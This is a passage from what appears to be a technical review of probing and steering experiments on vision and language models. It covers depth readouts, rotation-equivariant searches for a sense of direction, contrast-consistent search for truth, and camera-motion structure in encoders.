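Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, looked for depth in a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Sanghavi fitted probes on 675 photographs of indoor scenes to predict the average measured depth of each patch, and tested them on 654. The linear probe's average error fell from 1.13 metres before the first block to 0.88 metres at layer 8, then rose to 0.99 metres at the last layer.

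On an untrained copy, the lowest error was about 1.07 metres. Sanghavi attributes this fairly good result to position in the image, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows closer things than the top. Training reduced the error by only about 18% (the paper gives 23%).

Probes with a hidden layer and about 197,000 parameters had a best error of 0.92 metres, slightly worse than the linear probes, which had 769 parameters. Sanghavi concludes that depth occupies a clean linear subspace. But a larger probe can approximate any linear readout, so its worse score mainly shows that it overfitted.

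The paper's central claim is that the network represents boundaries before depth. A second set of probes detected whether a patch contained the edge of an object, and these did best at layer 5. The depth probes supposedly did best at layer 8, but their error at layer 5 was the same to the nearest millimetre. The stronger evidence is that boundary detection had nearly reached its best score by layer 3, while most of the improvement in depth came at layers 4 and 5.

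Sanghavi then removed the direction of the probe's weights $w$ from each activation $h$ and applied the same probe again. The error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing one of ten random directions reportedly changed it by less than 1%, although the paper's own figures give a rise of about 9% before the first block. Sanghavi calls the ablation the strongest single result and infers that depth is concentrated in one direction. With $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$, however, the probe's new output is

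$$w \cdot \big(h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w\big) + b = b.$$

The probe now gives the constant $b$ for every patch, whatever the network represents. The size of the rise depends on how far $b$ is from typical depths. This could explain why the rise was only 49% at layer 6, which Sanghavi takes as a sign that depth is spread over more directions there. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to $w$, so removing it hardly affects the probe. Testing whether depth is concentrated in one direction would require fitting a new probe after the removal.

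In a second experiment, Sanghavi let the network continue after the edit. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced one image's component along $\hat w$ with the other's and measured the effect with depth probes at later layers. An edit at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later and 18% at the last layer. An edit at layer 1 kept 12% one layer later and 0.6% at the last layer. Sanghavi takes the decay to mean that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But each layer has its own probe with its own weights. If the later probes read a different direction, the measured effect would shrink even if the network carried the edit forward unchanged.

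Both experiments test only what probes can decode, not the class the network outputs. Sanghavi acknowledges that a fully causal claim would require testing the effect on classification, as Mannes and colleagues did for patch position.

### Whether the output changes by the right amount

For a continuous variable, a good edit should change the output by the requested amount. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't test this for depth, because shifting a depth map sideways changes where things are but not how far away they are. In a smaller experiment, they copied an object's depth map elsewhere in the scene and gradually increased the copy's distance. A second object appeared in the picture and receded as the requested distance grew. But they had also shrunk the second object's outline to keep the perspective consistent, so its smaller size could come from the outline alone. They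 edited each map by hand and reported no measurements. A quantitative test would keep the outline fixed, vary the requested depth, and plot the depth estimated from the finished pictures against it.

A smooth relation between an edit's strength and its effect doesn't show that the edit changed the output as intended. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, edited a transformer that predicts what happens next in the video game Breakout. Moving its activations along the probe direction for the ball's horizontal position changed the predictions, and the size of the change correlated with the size of the edit (0.97). But Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the requested place. Larger edits in almost any direction would tend to cause larger changes, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

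The range of usable edit strengths can be narrow. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes features for "left" and "right" in FLUX, another image generator, and strengthens one while suppressing the other. At strength 3, the layout stayed the same in 79 of 80 pictures. At strength 10, the object was in the right half in 85% of pictures. At strength 30, 59 of the 80 pictures were degraded beyond recognition. These features respond to the words in the prompt, so they may select a side rather than a point along a continuous axis.

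A failed linear edit is weak evidence that a network has no continuous code, because the path of the edit can also cause an abrupt response. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX for ordered attributes such as straight, wavy and coily hair. The activations for the intermediate attributes lay on a curve, not on the straight line between the extremes. When they moved activations along a straight direction, the picture kept the first attribute and then jumped to the last. Following a learned curve gave a more gradual change. They didn't test spatial variables, but the same problem would arise for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where the pattern for an intermediate angle isn't the average of the patterns for two distant ones.

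Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, applied this kind of test to motion in three video generators. They took 52 starting noises from which each generator produced a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations at one layer about a quarter of the way towards a probe's direction for rightward motion. They did this only in the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, then tracked the ball in the finished video:

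| Result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls right after a rightward push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Rolls right when the prompt asks for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Rolls right after a leftward push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still clearly rolls left after a leftward push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The push clearly affects the direction of motion, since the reverse push never made the ball roll right. But the edit also often disrupts the motion. The reverse push should have left these videos largely unchanged, yet in Open-Sora only a third of them still showed a ball that clearly rolled left.

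The successful edits used a different vector for each place and time in the video. Together, these vectors can encode a whole path, such as a ball moving steadily to the right, so the edit may have inserted such a path without changing any general code for direction. When Kneifl and colleagues used the same vector everywhere, the video deteriorated before the ball changed course. They argue that averaging over places loses most of the signal because the ball covers only a few of them.

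Their score also distinguishes only left from right, so checking a push meant to turn the ball by 30° would require a finer measure. *CausalAlign* (2026) comes closer to one for camera movement by using a frozen pose estimator to recover the camera's path from the generated video.

Image editing methods can already control position more finely. *RoPEMover* (Oztas, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) moves an object by a chosen number of pixels by changing the rotary position codes of its patches during the first 20 denoising steps. The generator was first fine-tuned on pairs of pictures in which one object had moved, so the method doesn't show how the original network would respond. *DiTraj* (2025) uses position embeddings to control an object's path and distance from the camera in a video generator, without further training. That is better evidence that an unmodified generator relies on these codes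 to place objects. But designers supply the position codes, whereas the network has to compute the depth that Chen and colleagues edited.

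## Searching for a sense of direction through its behaviour under rotation

Most of the probes so far needed a value for every input, even if another network supplied it, as MiDaS did for Chen and colleagues. Sometimes nobody knows which values the network assigns, so there are none to fit. In 2023, Hänni and five colleagues proposed finding variables of this kind through the relations their values must satisfy. One of their examples is a vision network's sense of direction, such as which way is up in a picture. The main relation there is that the readout must turn with the picture.

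### The search for truth in language models

The idea comes from work on language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for an internal signal of whether a statement is true, without using any labels. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and one with the answer "no" ($x^-$). Exactly one of them is true, so their probabilities of being true should add up to 1. The method, contrast-consistent search, fits a linear readout $p$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, that minimises the average of

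$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. A readout that always gives 0.5 has no loss on the first term but a total loss of 0.25, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05. A readout that only detected whether a statement ended in "yes" or "no" would also satisfy both terms. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "yes" statements from the activation of each "yes" statement, and did the same for the "no" statements.

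Across five models and ten datasets, the readout was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. But the loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for the better of the two assignments. They also described how another relation between statements could identify the false side. If the search puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false one.

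### Relations as a loss

Hänni compares this approach to Ramsification, a method of giving meaning to a theory's undefined terms. Suppose a theory includes the claims that electrons have charge, that electrons cause lightning and that charged things tickle. Ramsification gives "electron" and "charge" whatever meanings make these claims as true as possible. However, a contrived meaning may fit as well as the natural one. Hänni suggests choosing only among the features that a trained network has learned, since the network presumably learned them because they were useful.

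A feature for direction within the picture maps each picture to a point on a circle, and it must be a simple function of the activations. Nobody can yet list a network's features, so in practice the search covers a family of candidates, such as all linear readouts of one layer. The network doesn't use most of these candidates.

Each relation $p$ has a loss $L_p$. The loss for an equation is the sum of squared violations, and the loss for the requirement that the readout isn't constant can be the negative variance of the readout. The search minimises the weighted sum $\sum_p \lambda_p L_p$, possibly with a penalty on complicated readouts.

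If the search uses too few relations, it may find something other than direction that satisfies them. Adding more reduces this risk but may build in a false assumption about how the network works, in which case nothing in the network will satisfy them all. Hänni's team had run none of the new experiments when the post appeared, and the direction example seems never to have had a published test, though much can be worked out on paper.

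### The rotation rule

Let $g(x)$ be the activation for picture $x$, and let $R_\alpha x$ be the picture turned by $\alpha$. A linear map $B$ takes the activation to a point in the plane, and the direction of that point from the origin is the readout. If $\mathrm{Rot}(\alpha)$ turns the plane by $\alpha$, the rule is

$$B\,g(R_\alpha x) = \mathrm{Rot}(\alpha)\,B\,g(x).$$

Turning each output back by the angle of its picture should therefore always give the same point. The following loss is a reconstruction of the proposal along these lines, not Hänni's own formula:

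$$L(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\alpha,\beta}\,\big\lVert \mathrm{Rot}(-\alpha)\,B\,g(R_\alpha x) - \mathrm{Rot}(-\beta)\,B\,g(R_\beta x)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x,\alpha}\lVert B\,g(R_\alpha x)\rVert^2 = 1,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, which one can approximate by sampling angles at random. The constraint on the right excludes $B = 0$, which would otherwise have a perfect loss. Any other constant output already violates the rule, because it doesn't turn with the picture.

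To see what the search looks for, treat the two coordinates of the output as one complex number $z(x)$, so that turning by $\alpha$ means multiplying by $e^{i\alpha}$. Expanding the square gives

$$L = 2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[e^{-i\alpha}\,z(R_\alpha x)\big]\Big|^2.$$

This formula does not refer to "up". Its inner average is zero for any part of $z$ that stays constant or goes round two, three or four times per full turn of the picture, so the search picks combinations of activations that go round exactly once per turn.

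As with any probe that has more weights than conditions to meet, the loss has to be measured on new pictures.

### Which way is up

Even on unlimited data, the rule leaves more open than a single constant. Suppose the readout $\hat\theta$ satisfies the rule, and let $k$ be any quantity that stays the same when the picture turns, such as one that depends only on which object the picture shows. Then $\hat\theta + k$ satisfies the rule as well:

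$$\hat\theta(R_\alpha x) + k(R_\alpha x) = \hat\theta(x) + \alpha + k(x).$$

There are no other solutions, because the difference between two readouts that both rise by $\alpha$ can't change when the picture turns. The zero point can therefore differ from picture to picture. Take an upright photograph of a house and an upright photograph of a tree, with offsets of 40° and 200°:

| Rotation of the picture | Readout for the house | Readout for the tree |
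|---|---|---|
| 0° | 40° | 200° |
| 90° | 130° | 290° |
| 180° | 220° | 20° |

Both columns follow the rule perfectly, so the loss is zero. But the two readouts in the first row differ by 160°, even though both photographs are upright. This can happen because the rule only constrains how the direction changes under rotation and doesn't determine which direction is up.

Restricting the search to linear readouts leaves fewer candidates but does not remove the problem. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ both satisfy the rule, so does $c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2$ for any complex numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$. The two terms generally combine differently in each picture, so the offset of their sum also varies between pictures.

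A mirror rule helps. Measure the angle from the vertical, so that flipping the picture left to right changes a tilt of 20° into −20°. If the readout has to change sign in the same way, the offsets must satisfy

$$k(\text{mirrored } x) = -k(x).$$

The mirror rule still allows a house to have an offset of 40° if the mirrored house has an offset of −40°. But if the offset $k$ depends only on the kind of object, the house and its mirror image have the same offset, so $2k$ must be a multiple of 360° and $k$ is either 0° or 180°. The same holds for any picture that is its own mirror image. In these cases, the mirror rule leaves only a choice between upright and upside down, though the choice can still differ between houses and trees.

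### The centre of brightness

Some readouts obey both rules without any learning. Take a round picture, measure the position $p$ of each pixel from the middle, and add up the positions weighted by brightness $I(p)$:

$$c(x) = \sum_p I(p)\,p.$$

This sum points from the middle of the picture towards its centre of brightness. When the picture turns by $\alpha$, each bright spot moves from $p$ to $\mathrm{Rot}(\alpha)\,p$, so $c$ also turns by $\alpha$, apart from small errors due to the pixel grid. It also flips correctly when the picture is mirrored. Because it is a linear function of the pixels, it is one of the solutions the search would consider if $g(x)$ were the picture itself.

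The centre of brightness agrees with the true direction fairly often. If the upper half of a daytime photograph has a brightness of 0.8 and the lower half 0.4, the centre of brightness lies above the middle by 14% of the radius. In a photograph of a lit street at night, with 0.1 above and 0.3 below, it lies 21% below the middle, so the readout is upside down, which is the kind of error that the mirror rule permits.

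A network's learned sense of up might do worse in the search than the centre of brightness. It would probably be less reliable for pictures at unusual angles, and each error adds to the loss. The centre of brightness follows the rotation rule almost perfectly, so the search would select it. A low loss is therefore no evidence of a learned direction, and can even suggest that the search has found something like the centre of brightness instead.

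Following Hänni's advice, a researcher could add the relation that exchanging light and dark leaves the direction unchanged, which this solution violates. The positions of all the pixels add up to zero, so $c$ reverses in the negative of a photograph, although the upward direction stays the same. The relation also excludes every other linear readout of the pixels that obeys the rotation rule. Such a readout must be zero for a uniform grey disc, because the disc looks the same at every angle. A picture and its negative add up to a uniform disc, so their readouts must be opposite.

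The new relation wouldn't exclude the centre of detail, which uses the strength of local contrast in place of brightness. An untrained network could supply this centre, since random filters followed by a ReLU respond more where there is more contrast. The relation could also exclude a real sense of direction. It depends on the network being able to tell which way up a negative is, and a network that has seen few negatives may not be able to.

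The two obvious controls are to run the same search on raw pixels and on an untrained network, using the same pictures. All three searches may reach a low loss, so a better comparison is how closely each readout matches the true direction on new photographs. A readout could also be tracking the direction of the light in the scene. This is harder to rule out, because the light's direction also turns and mirrors with the picture, and a network might well learn it.

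### Traces of the rotation

Rotating a square photograph inside a square frame leaves empty corners whose shape depends on the angle. The pattern repeats every 90°, so it averages out of the loss if the angles cover the full circle. But if a researcher samples only angles between −30° and 30°, each angle has its own border pattern, and a readout can track the rotation from the border alone. The readout would also appear to indicate which way is up, because the border depends on the tilt relative to the original photograph, which was almost certainly upright. Comparing the readout with the true direction therefore couldn't expose the mistake. Cropping every picture to the same circle after rotation removes the corners.

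Rotation also blurs a picture slightly, except at multiples of 90°, because the new pixels fall between the old ones. *REViT-v2* (2026) describes a network with rotation built into its architecture. In tests with random weights on 1,024 photographs, the version for eight rotations accumulated errors from its first layer onwards. The paper attributes these errors to interpolation at angles such as 45°. So a measured violation of the rule may come partly from rotating the picture.

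Encoders readily pick up such traces. *Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) altered ImageNet photographs in 30 ways, including blurring and adding noise, and trained small probes to identify the alteration from the activations of six encoders. The probes were right 93% to 98% of the time. People could see all of these alterations, so the result is only indirect evidence that encoders pick up the faint blur left by a rotation. One precaution is to rotate each picture twice, first by a random angle $\gamma$ and then by $\alpha - \gamma$, so that the amount of blur no longer reveals $\alpha$.

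Some pictures have no direction to read out. For example, if a picture looks the same after half a turn, its readout would have to equal itself plus 180°, which is only possible if the output is at the origin, where the angle is undefined. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) studies three vision networks using 360 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character, chosen because it has fewer symmetries than a digit such as 0.

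### Equivariance in trained networks

Researchers had measured how networks respond to rotation long before Hänni's proposal. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked how the activations of convolutional networks and older image descriptions change when the image does. The usual test looks for a matrix $M_\alpha$ such that

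$$g(R_\alpha x) \approx M_\alpha\, g(x)$$

for all pictures. One can fit it by linear regression on pairs of original and rotated pictures, as *Towards glass-box CNNs* (2021) does. If the activation doesn't change at all, $M_\alpha$ is the identity matrix and the network is invariant to the rotation.

A good fit can therefore come from parts of the activation that carry no information about direction, such as the identity of the object. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015), which trains networks on pairs of frames with known camera movements, corrects for this by dividing the matrix's prediction error by the amount the activation changed. The result is 0 if the prediction is perfect.

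The search for a direction looks for one plane in which the activation turns by exactly $\alpha$ when the picture turns by $\alpha$. It is closely related to the test that uses the matrices $M_\alpha$. If those matrices combine as rotations do, so that $M_\alpha M_\beta = M_{\alpha+\beta}$, then the activation must split into parts that stay fixed and planes that turn a whole number of times per turn of the picture. A plane that turns once gives a direction, and one that turns twice gives the orientation of a line or a grating.

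DINOv2 falls far short of an exact fit. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fitted matrix explained 43% to 45% of the variance in its activations after rotations of 30°, 60° and 90° within the picture. A matrix that had to preserve lengths and angles explained 17% to 31%. For rotations in depth, the general matrix explained 27% to 36%, and the restricted one explained about zero at best. Lower figures are to be expected there, because turning an object in depth brings new sides into view, and no matrix can supply what the first picture didn't show. All these figures describe the activation as a whole, so they don't rule out an exact direction in one plane among hundreds of dimensions.

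Other results confirm that the activations depend on which way up a picture is. Qiu and colleagues found that the similarity between the activations of a picture and its rotated copy fell with the angle in all five encoders, most steeply in DINOv2. Pawlowsky and colleagues rotated photographs by 90°, turned the resulting grid of patch activations back, and applied a linear readout that labels the object at each place. The overlap between the predicted labels and the true regions fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Interpolation can't be the cause, because a 90° rotation doesn't require any. Position embeddings don't seem to be the main cause either, since a version of the network without them dropped from 0.76 to 0.44. Either the content of the patches changes with their orientation, or the readout depends on the photograph being upright. A search therefore has something to find, though it could be as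 simple as an edge filter that prefers horizontal lines.

### Later experience with relations

Contrast-consistent search has the same kind of problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give a loss of zero. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 otherwise, and set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The ambiguity is the same as with rotation, except that the arbitrary choice is between two answers for each question instead of an angle for each picture.

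The proof doesn't show that a linear readout can express every such property, or that the search would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the search's accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and many runs separated the two words perfectly instead. When the prompt stated the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, the search found her opinion. Simpler methods that look for the largest differences among the activations often gave the same answers as contrast-consistent search, which suggests the relations had little influence on the result.

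The word at the end is the same in both statements of a pair, so the first term of the loss would penalise a readout of the word alone. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain the result by supposing that the model also represents combinations, such as whether the statement contains "banana" or a positive answer but not both, which does reverse between the two statements. To correct for this, they group similar pairs and subtract the average within each group, which removes the influence of the word.

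In the language model Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy from 53% to 77% with the random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% and 85%. Laurito and colleagues also found Alice's opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Their method didn't make the results less sensitive to the prompt's wording, and they say it can't separate what a model knows from what the model attributes to a character.

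More recent tests are no more encouraging. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tried several label-free methods on data with other prominent properties, such as the political leaning of a claim. Most methods found whichever property was most prominent, even when the prompt clearly specified another. Combining contrast-consistent search with labels from an easy task sometimes helped, but no method was reliable.

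Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, again including Hänni, tested another example from the framework, the value that a game-playing agent assigns to a situation. They trained agents to play Pong against each other. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the two players' values for the same moment should be $v$ and $-v$. The search found something resembling value in the last layer of the network that estimates value. In the separate network that chooses moves, it found which side the ball was on or approaching.

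Those properties also reverse when the players trade places, so they satisfy the rule as the centre of brightness satisfies the rotation rule. Value could be detected in the second network with a probe trained on labels. The work is the closest thing to a test of the proposal outside language, though Dumas and colleagues describe it as an initial exploration and didn't score the readouts numerically.

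### A few labelled pictures

Direction is a good case for testing the method, though it doesn't really need it, because direction is much easier to check than truth. Truth is hard to check because the method is meant for questions whose answers people don't know. Nearly all photographs are upright, so their direction can be assumed without anyone labelling them.

A small number of labels could also settle which way is up. Suppose the search finds $m$ independent readouts $z_1, \dots, z_m$ that obey the rotation rule on new pictures. The final readout is then

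$$z(x) = c_1 z_1(x) + \dots + c_m z_m(x),$$

and only the $m$ complex numbers $c_j$ remain to be chosen. That amounts to $2m$ real numbers, one of which only sets the overall scale. Each photograph with a known direction supplies one equation, so ten readouts need at least 19 labelled photographs, and some more to guard against chance. A supervised probe would have to fit two weights for every number in the activation.

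The number of labels needed is also informative. Hänni argues that if a few relations are enough to pick out a concept, the concept must be natural for the network, whereas a probe that needs many labels shows much less. If 30 labelled photographs of houses and streets gave the right direction for thousands of photographs of animals and furniture, and the same procedure failed on raw pixels and on an untrained network, the trained network would have to contain a direction with a shared zero. If each new kind of object needed its own labels, the search would have found only a separate quantity for each kind, which changes as the picture rotates.

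## Camera motion as a structure in feature space

Rotating a photograph imitates only one movement of a camera, a turn about its line of sight. A camera can also turn in two other ways and move in three directions. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, examined whether encoders arrange their activations according to these movements, so that the same camera motion changes the activation in the same way wherever it starts. (They are a different team from the one that edited depth in Stable Diffusion.)

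The idea goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in *Science and Hypothesis* that "a motionless being could never have acquired the concept of space". Such a being would have no reason to distinguish changes of position from other changes in what it sees. Encoders are motionless in this sense, since even those trained on video don't control the camera that recorded it.

### Rigid motions and relative pose

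A rigid motion moves points without changing the distances between them. It applies a rotation $R$ and then a translation $t$, taking a point $x$ to $Rx + t$. Two rigid motions in succession make another rigid motion, and each has an inverse, so rigid motions form a group. This group is SE(3), the special Euclidean group in three dimensions.

A camera's pose is the rigid motion that converts coordinates relative to the camera into coordinates of the room. If the poses in two frames are $P_1 = (R_1, t_1)$ and $P_2 = (R_2, t_2)$, the relative pose is

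$$P_1^{-1}P_2 = \big(R_1^\top R_2,\; R_1^\top (t_2 - t_1)\big),$$

which is the movement as seen from the first camera. (Chen and colleagues use its inverse, which holds the same information.) Six numbers describe it. Three give the translation, and the other three form a vector that points along the axis of rotation, with the angle in radians as its length.

Suppose a camera faces north at the point (2, 1) on the floor of a room, moves half a metre forward to (2, 1.5) and turns 30° to the left. With the axes in the order right, up, forward, the six numbers are (0, 0, 0.5) for the translation and (0, 0.52, 0) for the rotation in radians. A camera that starts at the same point facing east and makes the same movement ends up at (2.5, 1). Its room coordinates change differently, but the six numbers are the same.

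Adding these numbers only approximates combining the motions. Moving 1 metre forward and then turning 90° left leaves the camera 1 metre ahead of where it started, whereas turning first leaves it 1 metre to the left. The sum is the same in both cases, but the final positions are 1.41 metres apart. With a 10 cm move and a 5° turn, they are less than 1 cm apart. A code based on adding vectors therefore cannot match SE(3) exactly, and Chen and colleagues look for a match only over limited ranges of motion.

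### Neighbours and dimensions

They used four measures on videos of static rooms, with one activation vector for each frame. Two of the measures involve no fitting.

The shared-neighbour score compares two lists for each of 256 frames from a scene: the 10 other frames with the most similar activations and the 10 with the closest camera poses. The lists leave out frames close in time. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists, and random lists would share about 4%. Pose labels are used only for this comparison.

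DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 0.34 to 0.38 on frames far apart in time, almost as high as encoders trained on 3D geometry (0.35 to 0.40). An untrained copy of DINOv2 scored 0.11 in a separate comparison, so training accounts for most of the agreement. Several video encoders scored only 0.15 to 0.25. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used trained readouts and found strong 3D understanding in leading video generators. That finding need not contradict the low scores, because the networks differ and a trained readout can succeed even where overall similarity shows little, as it did for patch position in DINOv2.

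The second measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent directions in which the activations spread locally. One can estimate it without pose labels from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. A camera pose has six degrees of freedom, so Chen and colleagues looked for a value near 6. For DINOv2, one estimator gave 6.4 and another 9.2.

We can learn little about the encoder from a dimension estimate near 6. In a static room, the picture depends only on the camera's pose, and Chen and colleagues prove that the activations of any smooth encoder then occupy at most six dimensions. Estimates above 6 presumably reflect noise, motion blur or sparse sampling.

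### Rings and tori

Neighbourhoods and dimension are topological properties, which depend on how points connect and not on the exact distances between them. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) presents statistics for comparing representations by their topology, with less weight on their exact geometry.

A simple topological test is to change one property of a scene and examine the shape that the activations trace. *MAPS*, a dataset from 2025, contains 3D-rendered objects with controlled changes in hue, camera angle, lighting and size. The activations should trace a ring as the camera angle changes, because a full turn returns to the first picture, and an interval with two ends as size changes. The paper reports that pretrained vision models capture these shapes, although their training images contained no such continuous changes.

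Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, expanded the dataset to 2,618 objects and nine continuous properties of the scene. They rendered a strawberry with 100 background hues and from 100 camera angles. Both variables are circular, so together they should trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They passed 5,000 of these images through each network, reduced the activations to the ten directions in which they varied most, and used UMAP to plot them in three dimensions. Intermediate layers of several networks produced doughnut-like plots.

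UMAP arranges points mainly by their nearest neighbours and can tear a shape or join separate parts, so a UMAP plot is weak evidence of the data's shape. Persistent homology tests the shape numerically. It grows a ball around every data point and records which holes in the merged shape last over a wide range of ball sizes. A circle has one connected piece and one loop, while a torus has one piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity (*On the effectiveness of persistent homology*, 2022).

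Even this test can be inconclusive. *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026) analyses small patches of image motion that earlier work had modelled as a torus. A direct calculation gave no strong evidence for a torus. A more elaborate calculation from the earlier work couldn't distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle, which is like a torus except that one of its loops closes in reverse.

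Even a confirmed ring wouldn't show that a network had learned about camera angles. The pictures themselves form a closed loop, and any continuous encoder that gives each angle a different activation maps this loop to another. Raw pixels would also form a ring, and an untrained network's activations probably would too. A missing ring would be more informative, since it would mean that the encoder had merged views that look different.

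### One map for all movements

The other two measures need pose labels for fitting. If equal camera movements change the activation equally, a single matrix $W$ should turn the difference between two activations into the six numbers of the relative pose:

$$\Delta P \approx W\,(z_{t+s} - z_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is the activation for frame $t$, and $s$ is the gap between the frames. Chen and colleagues fitted $W$ by ridge regression on the first 80% of each video and tested it on the rest. $R^2$ was −0.28 for DINOv2 and −5.29 for raw pixels. The best of the 18 feature sets, from V-JEPA 2.1, reached only 0.09.

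For the fourth measure, they passed each activation through a small learned network $\varphi$, which they call a Poincaré adapter, before subtracting:

$$\Delta P \approx W\,\big(\varphi(z_{t+s}) - \varphi(z_t)\big).$$

They trained $\varphi$ and $W$ together on the first 80% of the frames, used the next 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last 10%. With DINOv2, $R^2$ averaged about 0.65 over three scenes from ScanNet, a collection of indoor videos with known camera poses.

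| Measure | Use of pose labels | DINOv2 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | Comparison | 0.37 | 0.11 (untrained network) |
| Intrinsic dimension | None | 6.4 or 9.2 | 4.0 or 5.0 (raw pixels) |
| Linear map | Fitting and testing | −0.28 | −5.29 (raw pixels) |
| Linear map after adapter | Fitting and testing | 0.61 to 0.65 | −0.12 (untrained network) |

The untrained network is a more useful control for the adapter than raw pixels, which gave strongly negative scores that mainly indicate overfitting, as in Shkolnikov's pixel control.

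The 0.65 figure is too optimistic because it is the best test score among 676 configurations. In another experiment, one configuration averaged 0.61 over 15 runs. That average is less affected by selection, although the configuration came from a search on the same three scenes. In similar runs, the median rotation error was 16.2°, compared with 27.5° when always predicting the average movement in the training frames.

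### Why the plain linear map failed

Chen and colleagues conclude from the failure of the plain linear map that the activations lie on a curved surface, which the adapter must unroll. But the adapter that scored 0.61 was itself linear. With $\varphi(z) = Az$,

$$W(Az_{t+s} - Az_t) = WA\,(z_{t+s} - z_t),$$

and $WA$ is just another matrix with six rows. Since $A$ has 20 rows, the product can equal any such matrix, so the adapter adds nothing that the plain linear map couldn't express.

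A good linear map therefore existed for these scenes, so the failure must have another cause. The two experiments used different layers, frame gaps and ways of limiting the weights. The adapter's training stopped after at most four passes through the data, which may have prevented overfitting better than the ridge penalty did.

The same algebra casts doubt on the reported benefit of adapting each picture before subtracting. Applying the adapter to the difference instead lowered $R^2$ to 0.48. If the adapter is linear and has no constant term, the readout can compute the same functions in either order, so the gap must come from the training procedure or from a different network in the second version.

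A linear adapter makes the result stronger in one respect, because it can select and rescale directions but can't straighten a curve. Any straight structure it reads was therefore already in the activations. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) also found that a few directions hold most of what linear probes use to read a picture's geometry.

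### From three scenes to hundreds

The three scenes were exceptions. Chen and colleagues fitted separate adapters to 913 scenes from five collections. The table shows the share of scenes with $R^2$ above 0 and above 0.3.

| Collection | Scenes | DINOv2, above 0 | DINOv2, above 0.3 | V-JEPA 2.1, above 0 | V-JEPA 2.1, above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-Scenes | 10 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 70% |
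| ScanNet | 707 | 31% | 3% | 35% | 4% |
| ARKitScenes | 133 | 58% | 1% | 62% | 2% |
| TUM RGB-D | 17 | 35% | 12% | 41% | 12% |
| 7-Scenes | 46 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

With DINOv2, only about 20 of the 707 ScanNet scenes scored above 0.3, even though each score was the best of 126 configurations on the test frames. In more than two thirds of the scenes, the readout was no better than guessing the mean.

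Chen and colleagues mainly blame the data. Scenes with more than 3,000 pairs of frames gave a positive $R^2$ 81% of the time, while 7-Scenes had only about 40 test pairs per scene. This is plausible, because a linear map from DINOv2 has 4,608 weights. Splitting the frames by time also makes the test hard, since the later frames may show a part of the room that the earlier ones don't. However, a code for motion that doesn't depend on the surroundings should still work there.

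A second team got similarly low scores. Nordström, Loiseau and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Multi-View Geometry Through Self-Distillation*, introduced Poincar3, an encoder that learns from several views of the same scene without 3D labels. In September 2026, they tested it with their own version of the adapter, written from the description in *SeeSE3* because no code was available. They fitted one adapter to each of 20 ScanNet++ scenes, repeated this ten times, and counted negative scores as zero.

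DINOv3 averaged 0.046. Poincar3 averaged 0.053 when given one frame at a time and 0.098 when also given seven other frames from the video. Even then, only 7.1% of scenes exceeded 0.3. Two other encoders also improved with more frames. The extra frames may help by showing how the camera is moving, since a camera that is turning left will often still be turning left a second later. The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder represents the camera's position better.

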